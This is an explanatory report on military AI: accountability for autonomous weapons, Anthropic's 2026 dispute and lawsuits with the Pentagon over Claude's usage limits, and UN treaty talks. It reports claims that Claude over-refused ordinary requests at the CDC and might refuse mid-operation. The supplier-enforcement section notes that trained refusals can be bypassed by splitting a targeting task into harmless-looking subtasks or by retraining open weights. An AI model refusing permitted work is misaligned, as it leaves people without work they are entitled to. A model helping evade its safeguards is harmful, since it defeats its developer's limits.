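Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a family for soldiers and kills them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it might be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes make mistakes, the commander could not predict or control this one, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

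The usual reply is that the commander who chose to use the weapon remains liable. The April doctrine makes commanders responsible for following the laws of war whatever automated tool they use. According to the Romanian outlet Prompt Media (2026), the UN holds that states and individuals stay responsible under international law because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Commanders already answer for weapons whose exact effects they cannot predict, such as artillery.

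This reply is convincing about states, which owe reparation for unlawfully killing civilians whether a soldier or a program picked the target. It is less convincing about criminal guilt, because war crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. A commander who launches a weapon over a town after reading that it often mistakes civilians for soldiers could meet that standard, but one who relied in good faith on a favourable test report probably would not. Command responsibility, the doctrine under which commanders can be guilty of crimes they failed to prevent, is also hard to apply, because it covers crimes by subordinates and a machine cannot commit a crime.

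Part of the accountability gap exists without AI. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, because it found that they had not intended to hit a hospital. AI could widen the gap by allowing more people to truthfully say that they had not intended the harm. It could also narrow the gap if the weapon logged what its sensors detected and what its operators did, since investigators rarely have such a record of a soldier's decision.

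There is also a danger that the person nearest to the weapon will be blamed for a failure he or she had no real chance to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It would be unfair to blame the operator who had 20 seconds per target as heavily as the officer who assigned 30 targets in ten minutes, since the officer had time to think and could have assigned more people or fewer targets.

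A second article on The Cove, about command responsibility in algorithmic targeting, offers five draft procedures for military units to use until formal doctrine covers the subject. Such rules would help courts as well as soldiers, because it is easier to prove that an officer skipped a required check than to prove recklessness in general.

Minab may test how well these principles work. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, a finding that does not depend on what the software did. Individual responsibility is much harder to assign. The candidates include whoever failed to update the database, ignored the warnings, approved the target or set the pace of the campaign. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would require the Pentagon to release its report, and the House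 version sets a deadline of 30 days after the report is completed.

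## Can a company limit what the military does with its AI?

A company can refuse to sell its AI for a particular use. But it has little power over a military that already runs the model on its own computers, and none over what rival companies sell. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows both limits. In February 2026 the company refused to let the US military use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by banning Anthropic's products from military work. A court in California found one version of the ban unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September.

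### From contract to ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the mostly undisputed history. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department still gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

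In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo then required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

That month US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that they used Claude in the operation. Accounts of Anthropic's reaction differ. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation, apparently this one. The law firm Steptoe, in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), describes stronger evidence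 before the appeals court, which was that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The California court found no evidence of what worried the executive, or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Before the ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly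 refused on 26 February.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier models at the time were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The failures OpenAI found in its own models later that year support this concern.

A manufacturer also knows things about its product that a customer may not, and an engine maker can refuse to approve an engine for untested conditions without trying to direct air force operations. In an email to Michael, Amodei said Anthropic based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

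Anthropic objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy millions of separate records about where people go and what they buy, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person. An "all lawful purposes" standard offers little protection against uses that the law does not yet address. It also offers little against autonomous weapons, because the main US rules on them are in a directive that the defense secretary can rewrite.

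However, concerns about reliability do not fully justify a ban in the contract. The department has its own procedures for testing and approving autonomous weapons, and it could agree that Claude is not ready but insist on deciding for itself when it is. Anthropic's position was also partly political. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

### The Pentagon's argument

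The department's main argument is that the elected government should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress makes the law, and commanders answer to both, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. The military also uses software from many suppliers, and if each could add its own rules, commanders would have to follow many private policies that might conflict or change.

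A restriction that sounds clear can be ambiguous in use. If Claude helped a warship choose which incoming missiles to shoot down, it would be unclear whether the ship had a fully autonomous weapon. A captain should not have to settle that with a company's lawyers during an attack. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a navy could not rely on it while under missile attack.

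The department also feared that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation, with lives at stake. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses.

There is little evidence that Claude would fail in this way. The government's main example was that Claude refused some prompts in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

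At a hearing in May, two appeals judges focused on a broader worry, that Claude is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". But the government has conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. If models are that unpredictable, that is also a reason to keep them out of autonomous weapons, as Anthropic wanted.

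Each side had a good case for leaving the deal. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Both sides agreed that the department could choose a different model. The department said switching models was not enough, because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to it, so Claude would remain in the supply chain even if the department ended its own contract.

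### The ban and the two court cases

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. The government later conceded that no law authorised this ban.

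Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The talks nevertheless failed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It needed two cases because Hegseth had relied on two laws:

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
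| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked for the time being | 8 April: left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

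The March injunction and the April ruling covered different designations and both stood, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the April ruling undid the injunction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges in April considered the financial risk to one company "relatively contained" and did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war.

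In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. In it, Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation. The government stopped defending that claim after Anthropic explained how Claude Gov works. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts and cannot change or shut down the model once it is in use. It can only offer a new version, which the department tests before deciding whether to install it.

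Lin held that the first law covers covert sabotage and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, but she found no evidence that the company would secretly tamper with its model. She also noted that officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

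The D.C. Circuit read the second law much more broadly. That law covers the risk that a person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as accepting that the company acted "with noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

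The two courts also drew opposite conclusions about free speech from largely the same facts. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had led to the punishment. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term. Lin's view fits the language of the February announcements better, since Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". But Anthropic had publicly advocated AI safety for years, and the ban came only after it refused the department's terms.

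Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough for weapons. The appeals court considered only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved.

The September ruling could affect other companies too, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, a defense secretary could try to exclude any of them, though he would still have to show that national security required it.

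On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), a Lawfare article, predicts that the court will agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

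### What the ban has done so far

The Pentagon still relied on Anthropic's Claude models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. Its deadline for ending all work with the company was 30 September.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces remarks that Michael made on CNBC on 20 November. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities" or supply-chain activities, which leaves room for other uses. He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The court record describes only two uses that Anthropic refused to allow in the negotiations, and neither is that broad. Michael may have been thinking of the company's general usage policy, which prohibits designing weapons.

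Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, valuing the company at almost $2 trillion. That valuation does not show that the ban was harmless, because Lin's injunction blocked most of the orders within a month. Anthropic had estimated that the full set could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. A smaller company might not have survived the month before the injunction or been able to pay for two lawsuits.

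### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban. The company said publicly at the time that the agreement ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Under the agreement, OpenAI would also run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances.

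This sounds close to what Anthropic had asked for, but the contract language OpenAI published was weaker. It allowed use for all lawful purposes and prohibited the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon that had passed the department's review might not violate the clause. If the department loosened its policy, the clause could weaken further.

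Running the models only in the cloud is a more substantial limit, because a jammed drone would lose access to them. Software that plans attacks from a headquarters would still have access. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". He was not neutral, having just lost the Pentagon's business to a rival, but the wording of the clause lends his view some support.

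The other two companies appear to have set fewer public conditions. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons. This removed a barrier to military work but does not show what Google's contract allows. The press reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns is consistent with this, but he made it while trying to win a negotiation.

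Some employees disagreed with their companies' approach. A group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

### How a supplier can enforce its limits

Suppose a company's contract prohibits the use of its model in autonomous weapons. The company has four main ways to make that limit effective, and how well they work depends largely on who controls the computers:

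| Method | Model on computers the supplier controls | Model on computers the military controls | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Supplier may notice a violation and can sue | Supplier can sue but may never learn of a violation | A licence can set terms, but the developer rarely knows who is using the model |
| Refusals trained into the model | Work unless users find a way around them | Same, but the supplier can close gaps only by providing a new version | Users can retrain the model to remove them |
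| Control of cloud access | Supplier can monitor, filter or cut off use | None | None |
| Staff on site | Can see some uses and decline to help | Same, for as long as the military lets them stay | Usually none |

Anthropic's position with Claude Gov mostly matched the third column. Its contract banned use in autonomous weapons, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the ban. The monitoring software in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. This undercuts the claim that Anthropic held a veto over operations. A contract still matters, because government lawyers and contractors generally try to keep to it, but Anthropic was relying on the military to police itself.

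A company can train a model to refuse certain requests without knowing what the customer is doing, but this works less well when a limit depends on how the answer will be used. If software sends Claude a drone's camera image with a request to identify missile launchers, the request looks the same whether an analyst will check the answer or a weapon will act on it immediately. Claude would have to refuse in both cases or help in both. A model could more easily refuse an explicit instruction to choose a person to kill, but a contractor could divide that job into smaller tasks that each look harmless.

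Cloud access gives a supplier much more power over how the military uses its AI, so armed forces do not want to depend on it. A company that can cut off a prohibited use can also cut off a lawful one by mistake, and an enemy who breaks into the company's systems might deliberately shut off lawful uses.

A company's staff on site may learn things that monitoring software would not reveal, such as how the military uses the model's answers. But secrecy rules can stop them from telling their employer what they have seen, and the military can withdraw their access.

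The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, run and alter it. In 2024, researchers linked to China's military described an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's open model Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. The Pentagon could also replace a restricted model with an open one. But the best open models have usually trailed the best closed ones, and many come from China. Basumallik and colleagues note that the defence act for fiscal 2026 bans some foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

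A supplier can also withhold its next model. A deployed version of Claude does not improve by itself, so a military that loses access to new versions will gradually fall behind one that has them. But this gives the company leverage only while its rivals have nothing as good. Trump's June memorandum on military AI gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying rules so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. If no rival could match the model, the government might return to Hegseth's other threat and try to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it. Lin's ruling did not decide whether that would be lawful.

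## Can states agree to restrict autonomous weapons?

States agree that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and in September 2026, after years of trying, they agreed on a description of such weapons. They have not agreed on any new binding rule. In November, about 100 countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A conference in Geneva instead gave government experts two more years to work on a text that may or may not be binding. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because a software update can let a supervised weapon operate without supervision.

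### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, the formal name for the laws of war, has three main rules for attacks:

- *Distinction*: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- *Proportionality*: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
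- *Precautions*: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. They must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The last two rules are especially hard to follow with a drone that hunts missile lorries and has no radio link. It may find one lorry in an empty field and another outside a school, and it cannot receive an order to cancel an attack.

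None of these rules expressly requires a person to approve each attack. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether these bodies of law are enough.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

The leading proposal for new rules, which the ICRC (2026) supports, would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest.

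The ban on unpredictable weapons would mostly make existing law more specific. A weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit is probably indiscriminate, and the law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks.

The ban on targeting people would go further. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon that would be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. A drone that attacks tanks would remain legal, even though it kills their crews, because its target profile represents a vehicle.

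The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a machine may not recognise that they are. The ICRC also fears that police forces would use such weapons.

A gun guarding a base against an infantry assault may have no civilians near it, as an army could object, but it could still shoot an attacker who is trying to surrender. A person at a guard post also often has time to approve each shot, and buyers of South Korea's armed turret demanded that a person do so.

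For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants to allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. This rule would also prohibit drones from targeting propane tanks, as the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia apparently did. The drawback for armies is that these weapons could not attack ordinary vans carrying enemy ammunition.

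Russia says it sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians. The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread devastation. Neither argument is conclusive. Better aim could reduce accidental harm in a given attack, but an army with more precise weapons may also attack more often or choose civilian targets. New rules would do little to restrain a government that already ignores the ban on attacking civilians.

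### The experts' report of September 2026

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2021 an expert group failed to agree on a substantive report, and its chair could only issue the draft as his own summary. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, attributes much of the failure to Russia, India and Cuba.

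A later group did better, adopting its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It had met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. The report contains "elements of an instrument", meaning components for a future agreement whose legal form states have not chosen.

The first element is the description of an autonomous weapon. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A few hours before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch put on record how delegates understood the revised wording. An automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting contains two clarifications.

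First, the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The group considered but did not adopt proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A drone with a switch that lets it hunt for targets by itself would fit the description, even if its makers expected crews to leave the switch off.

Second, a group of targets counts as a "specific group" only if people chose it. A drone that is given only a class of targets, such as "tanks", is still an autonomous weapon. The US directive makes nearly the same distinction.

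The report treats "control and human judgment" as necessary for complying with the law and describes how people may exercise them. Many campaigners had wanted "meaningful human control". According to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had resisted an earlier phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", because it considered this a new term that humanitarian law does not require.

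States can read the compromise in very different ways. Italy noted that people can exercise control directly or indirectly. Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control. On that reading, limits that people set before launch could be enough, as they can be under British policy. Austria, which wants people always to remain in control, might not accept that reading.

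The report also contains measures for testing, reducing risks and keeping people accountable. States bargained carefully over these measures. A draft would have required states to ensure that people understand a weapon's use and expected effects. In the last week, the chair changed this to a requirement that people *can* understand them, because nobody can guarantee that a person has understood.

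He also deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, and that "should" might weaken states' existing duties. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, shows that Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

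The July draft already lacked the two rules the ICRC most wanted to add, which would ban targeting people and allow only targets that are military by nature. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Human Rights Watch still welcomes the description, the affirmation of human control and the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law.

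France said more work is needed on legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, technical standards for tests, and how to hold people accountable in practice. The United States also wants more discussion of when states should review modified weapons. This question matters a great deal for weapons that can change with every software update.

### What happened at the Review Conference

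The experts recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse their elements and decide on the next step by consensus. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows how far apart states were on that step:

| State | What it wanted next |
|---|---|
| Austria, South Africa, Panama | Negotiations on a new agreement |
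| Switzerland | Negotiations towards a binding agreement, possibly with some non-binding parts |
| France | Further work that could include negotiations, but France was open to compromise |
| United States | Several years of expert work, with more meetings each year |
| India | More time for deliberation, and nothing that stigmatises the technology |
| China | A mandate that every state could accept |
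| Russia | A new mandate for discussion, without new restrictions |

The US position is less obstructive than it may seem, because legal and technical details take time to work out. But experts had already discussed the subject for more than ten years, and Austria argued that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the remaining questions.

The conference opened on 16 November. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted it to approve one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty. Ukraine is at war and is developing such weapons itself, but the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that it was among the states that supported or would accept a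 protocol.

Majority support for binding rules was not enough. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Infocom, a Greek news site. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, which had also counted India among the key opponents and named Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leading supporters of negotiations.

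Diplomats told reporters that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had forced the conference to cancel some formal sessions. These disputes also kept the conference from its ordinary task of reviewing the convention and its existing protocols. Delegates spent much of the last night arguing over a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

States gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that the group will continue developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with "other possible measures". In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, which any state can still block.

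Supporters of the deal can point to a small advance, since the new mandate is for an instrument and the old one was only for elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. An unnamed diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

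The subject of the mandate may matter as much as its legal form. A binding instrument about applying existing law could still leave out a ban on targeting people if states regard that ban as new law. The phrase "other possible measures" allows states to argue for including the ban.

Campaigners also objected to the secrecy of the talks. Stop Killer Robots said delegates excluded observers from many discussions. At the start of the experts' last session, Russia had said it would no longer agree to outside groups taking part if any of them accused a state.

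### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the CCW

Votes in the UN General Assembly show broader support because no state has a veto there. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted its resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record. The committee draft called on the CCW parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

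In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. According to the ICRC, 163 states backed it, far more than the roughly 100 that supported a treaty in Geneva. This is partly because all 193 UN members can vote in the Assembly. The wording probably matters too, because a state can vote to negotiate an "instrument" without committing to a binding treaty.

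The UN General Assembly could start treaty negotiations itself and decide by majority. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the text by a vote a few days later. In 2017 a majority of states negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons under the Assembly's authority, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Panama has suggested another possibility. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of parties can call a conference to discuss a new protocol. The 70 parties that backed negotiations in September would be enough to call one, but adopting a protocol would probably still require consensus.

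Moving the talks also has drawbacks. India and South Korea warned against splitting the work between several forums, and so did South Africa, which supports negotiations. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China or Israel could include stricter rules, but they would not bind several of the armed forces most likely to use the weapons. A text that all four countries accept may restrict very little. Supporters of a stricter treaty hope that it would still influence states that do not join by making the weapons disreputable and harder to sell.

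### Voluntary declarations

Some governments have made political commitments instead, which are quicker to agree on but easier to abandon. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) treats work in the General Assembly and in smaller groups of states as parallel to the CCW talks.

In 2023 the United States launched the best-known commitment, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It calls for legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, thorough testing, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but it does not ban any weapons. The United States already had most of these procedures, so endorsing the declaration meant few changes for it.

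A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign. The fall in support suggests that major powers have become less willing to accept even non-binding principles.

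### Why a ban would be hard to verify

Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify by inspecting hardware. A semi-autonomous drone may have the same camera, computer and warhead as an autonomous one, and differ only in a few lines of code that make it wait for a person's approval. Arms inspectors usually count objects such as warships and missile silos, which take years to build and which satellites can photograph.

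A treaty could allow inspectors to read the software on randomly chosen drones. If 1% of a state's 10,000 drones ran forbidden code, checking 300 would find at least one about 95% of the time. The state could avoid detection by not installing the code until it needed the weapons. If an update takes ten minutes per drone, 100 technicians could convert all 10,000 in about 17 hours.

Few armed forces would allow the inspections anyway, because an enemy who obtained the code could learn how to fool the drone. When Türkiye joined the consensus on the experts' report, it stated for the record that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data.

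Defining autonomous weapons by capability helps with part of the problem, because inspectors would not have to prove how a crew used a drone if its installed software already let it choose targets. But if "capable" also included anything the drone could do after an update, the definition would cover many ordinary drones with a camera and a good chip, and states would be reluctant to ban so much. This is one reason the unresolved question about modified weapons is important.

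Researchers have proposed checking records of attacks instead of inspecting weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a scheme that could work like this:

1. For each attack, the weapon system stores its sensor images, the chosen target and the operator's approval, with the time of each.
2. A program computes a short code from the whole record. Any later change to the record would produce a different code.
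3. The state sends only the code to an international body, so the images stay secret.
4. If somebody questions the attack, the state hands over the record, and the body checks that it still matches the code.

This would prevent a state from inventing an approval after a wrongful attack, but software could still press the approve button during the attack, or the state could send no code at all. The scheme would work best for states that want to prove their good conduct, and it would make a missing record suspicious.

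Rules about what a weapon attacks are easier to check than rules about who decided to attack. If a treaty banned target profiles of people, investigators could check for violations using the kind of evidence found in the code of the Zaporizhzhia drones. However, a state that expected such an investigation could encrypt its weapons' software or make it erase itself on impact.

The United States proposes that states voluntarily share how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, partly as a transparency measure. These exchanges could reduce misunderstandings between rivals without requiring anyone to reveal code. But each state would choose what to disclose, so the exchanges would not expose deliberate cheating.

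### Lessons from landmines and blinding lasers

Anti-personnel mines are the closest precedent, because they are autonomous weapons that target people. Because the CCW works by consensus, its members agreed to only modest new limits on mines in 1996. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the convention, and they signed a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

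The landmine ban reduced production and trade even though it had no strong inspection system. Deminers and doctors could see when someone broke it, because mines remain in the ground and cause recognisable injuries. An autonomous drone leaves much less distinctive evidence. The treaty has also weakened as states have felt threatened. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and by early 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left the treaty, citing the danger from Russia.

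Blinding lasers are a more encouraging case. States banned them in a 1995 CCW protocol, before any army had used them widely, and the ICRC cites the protocol as evidence that early action works. The United States, Russia and China have joined it. The protocol is not enforced by inspectors, but no army is known to have fielded such lasers in large numbers since.

The protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep their laser rangefinders and laser-guided bombs and gave up a weapon that few of them needed. The experts' description of autonomous weapons is based on what the weapons can do. A laser ban written that way might have covered some of those rangefinders and would have met far more resistance.

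Autonomous weapons are harder to give up than blinding lasers because many armed forces expect them to work where jamming stops remotely piloted drones. A ban limited to weapons that target people would be closer to the ban on blinding lasers, since armies could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and missiles. But they would still give up more than they did under the laser ban. Pilots in Ukraine already use small drones to hunt individual soldiers, and jamming gives both sides a reason to want drones that can do this without a radio link.
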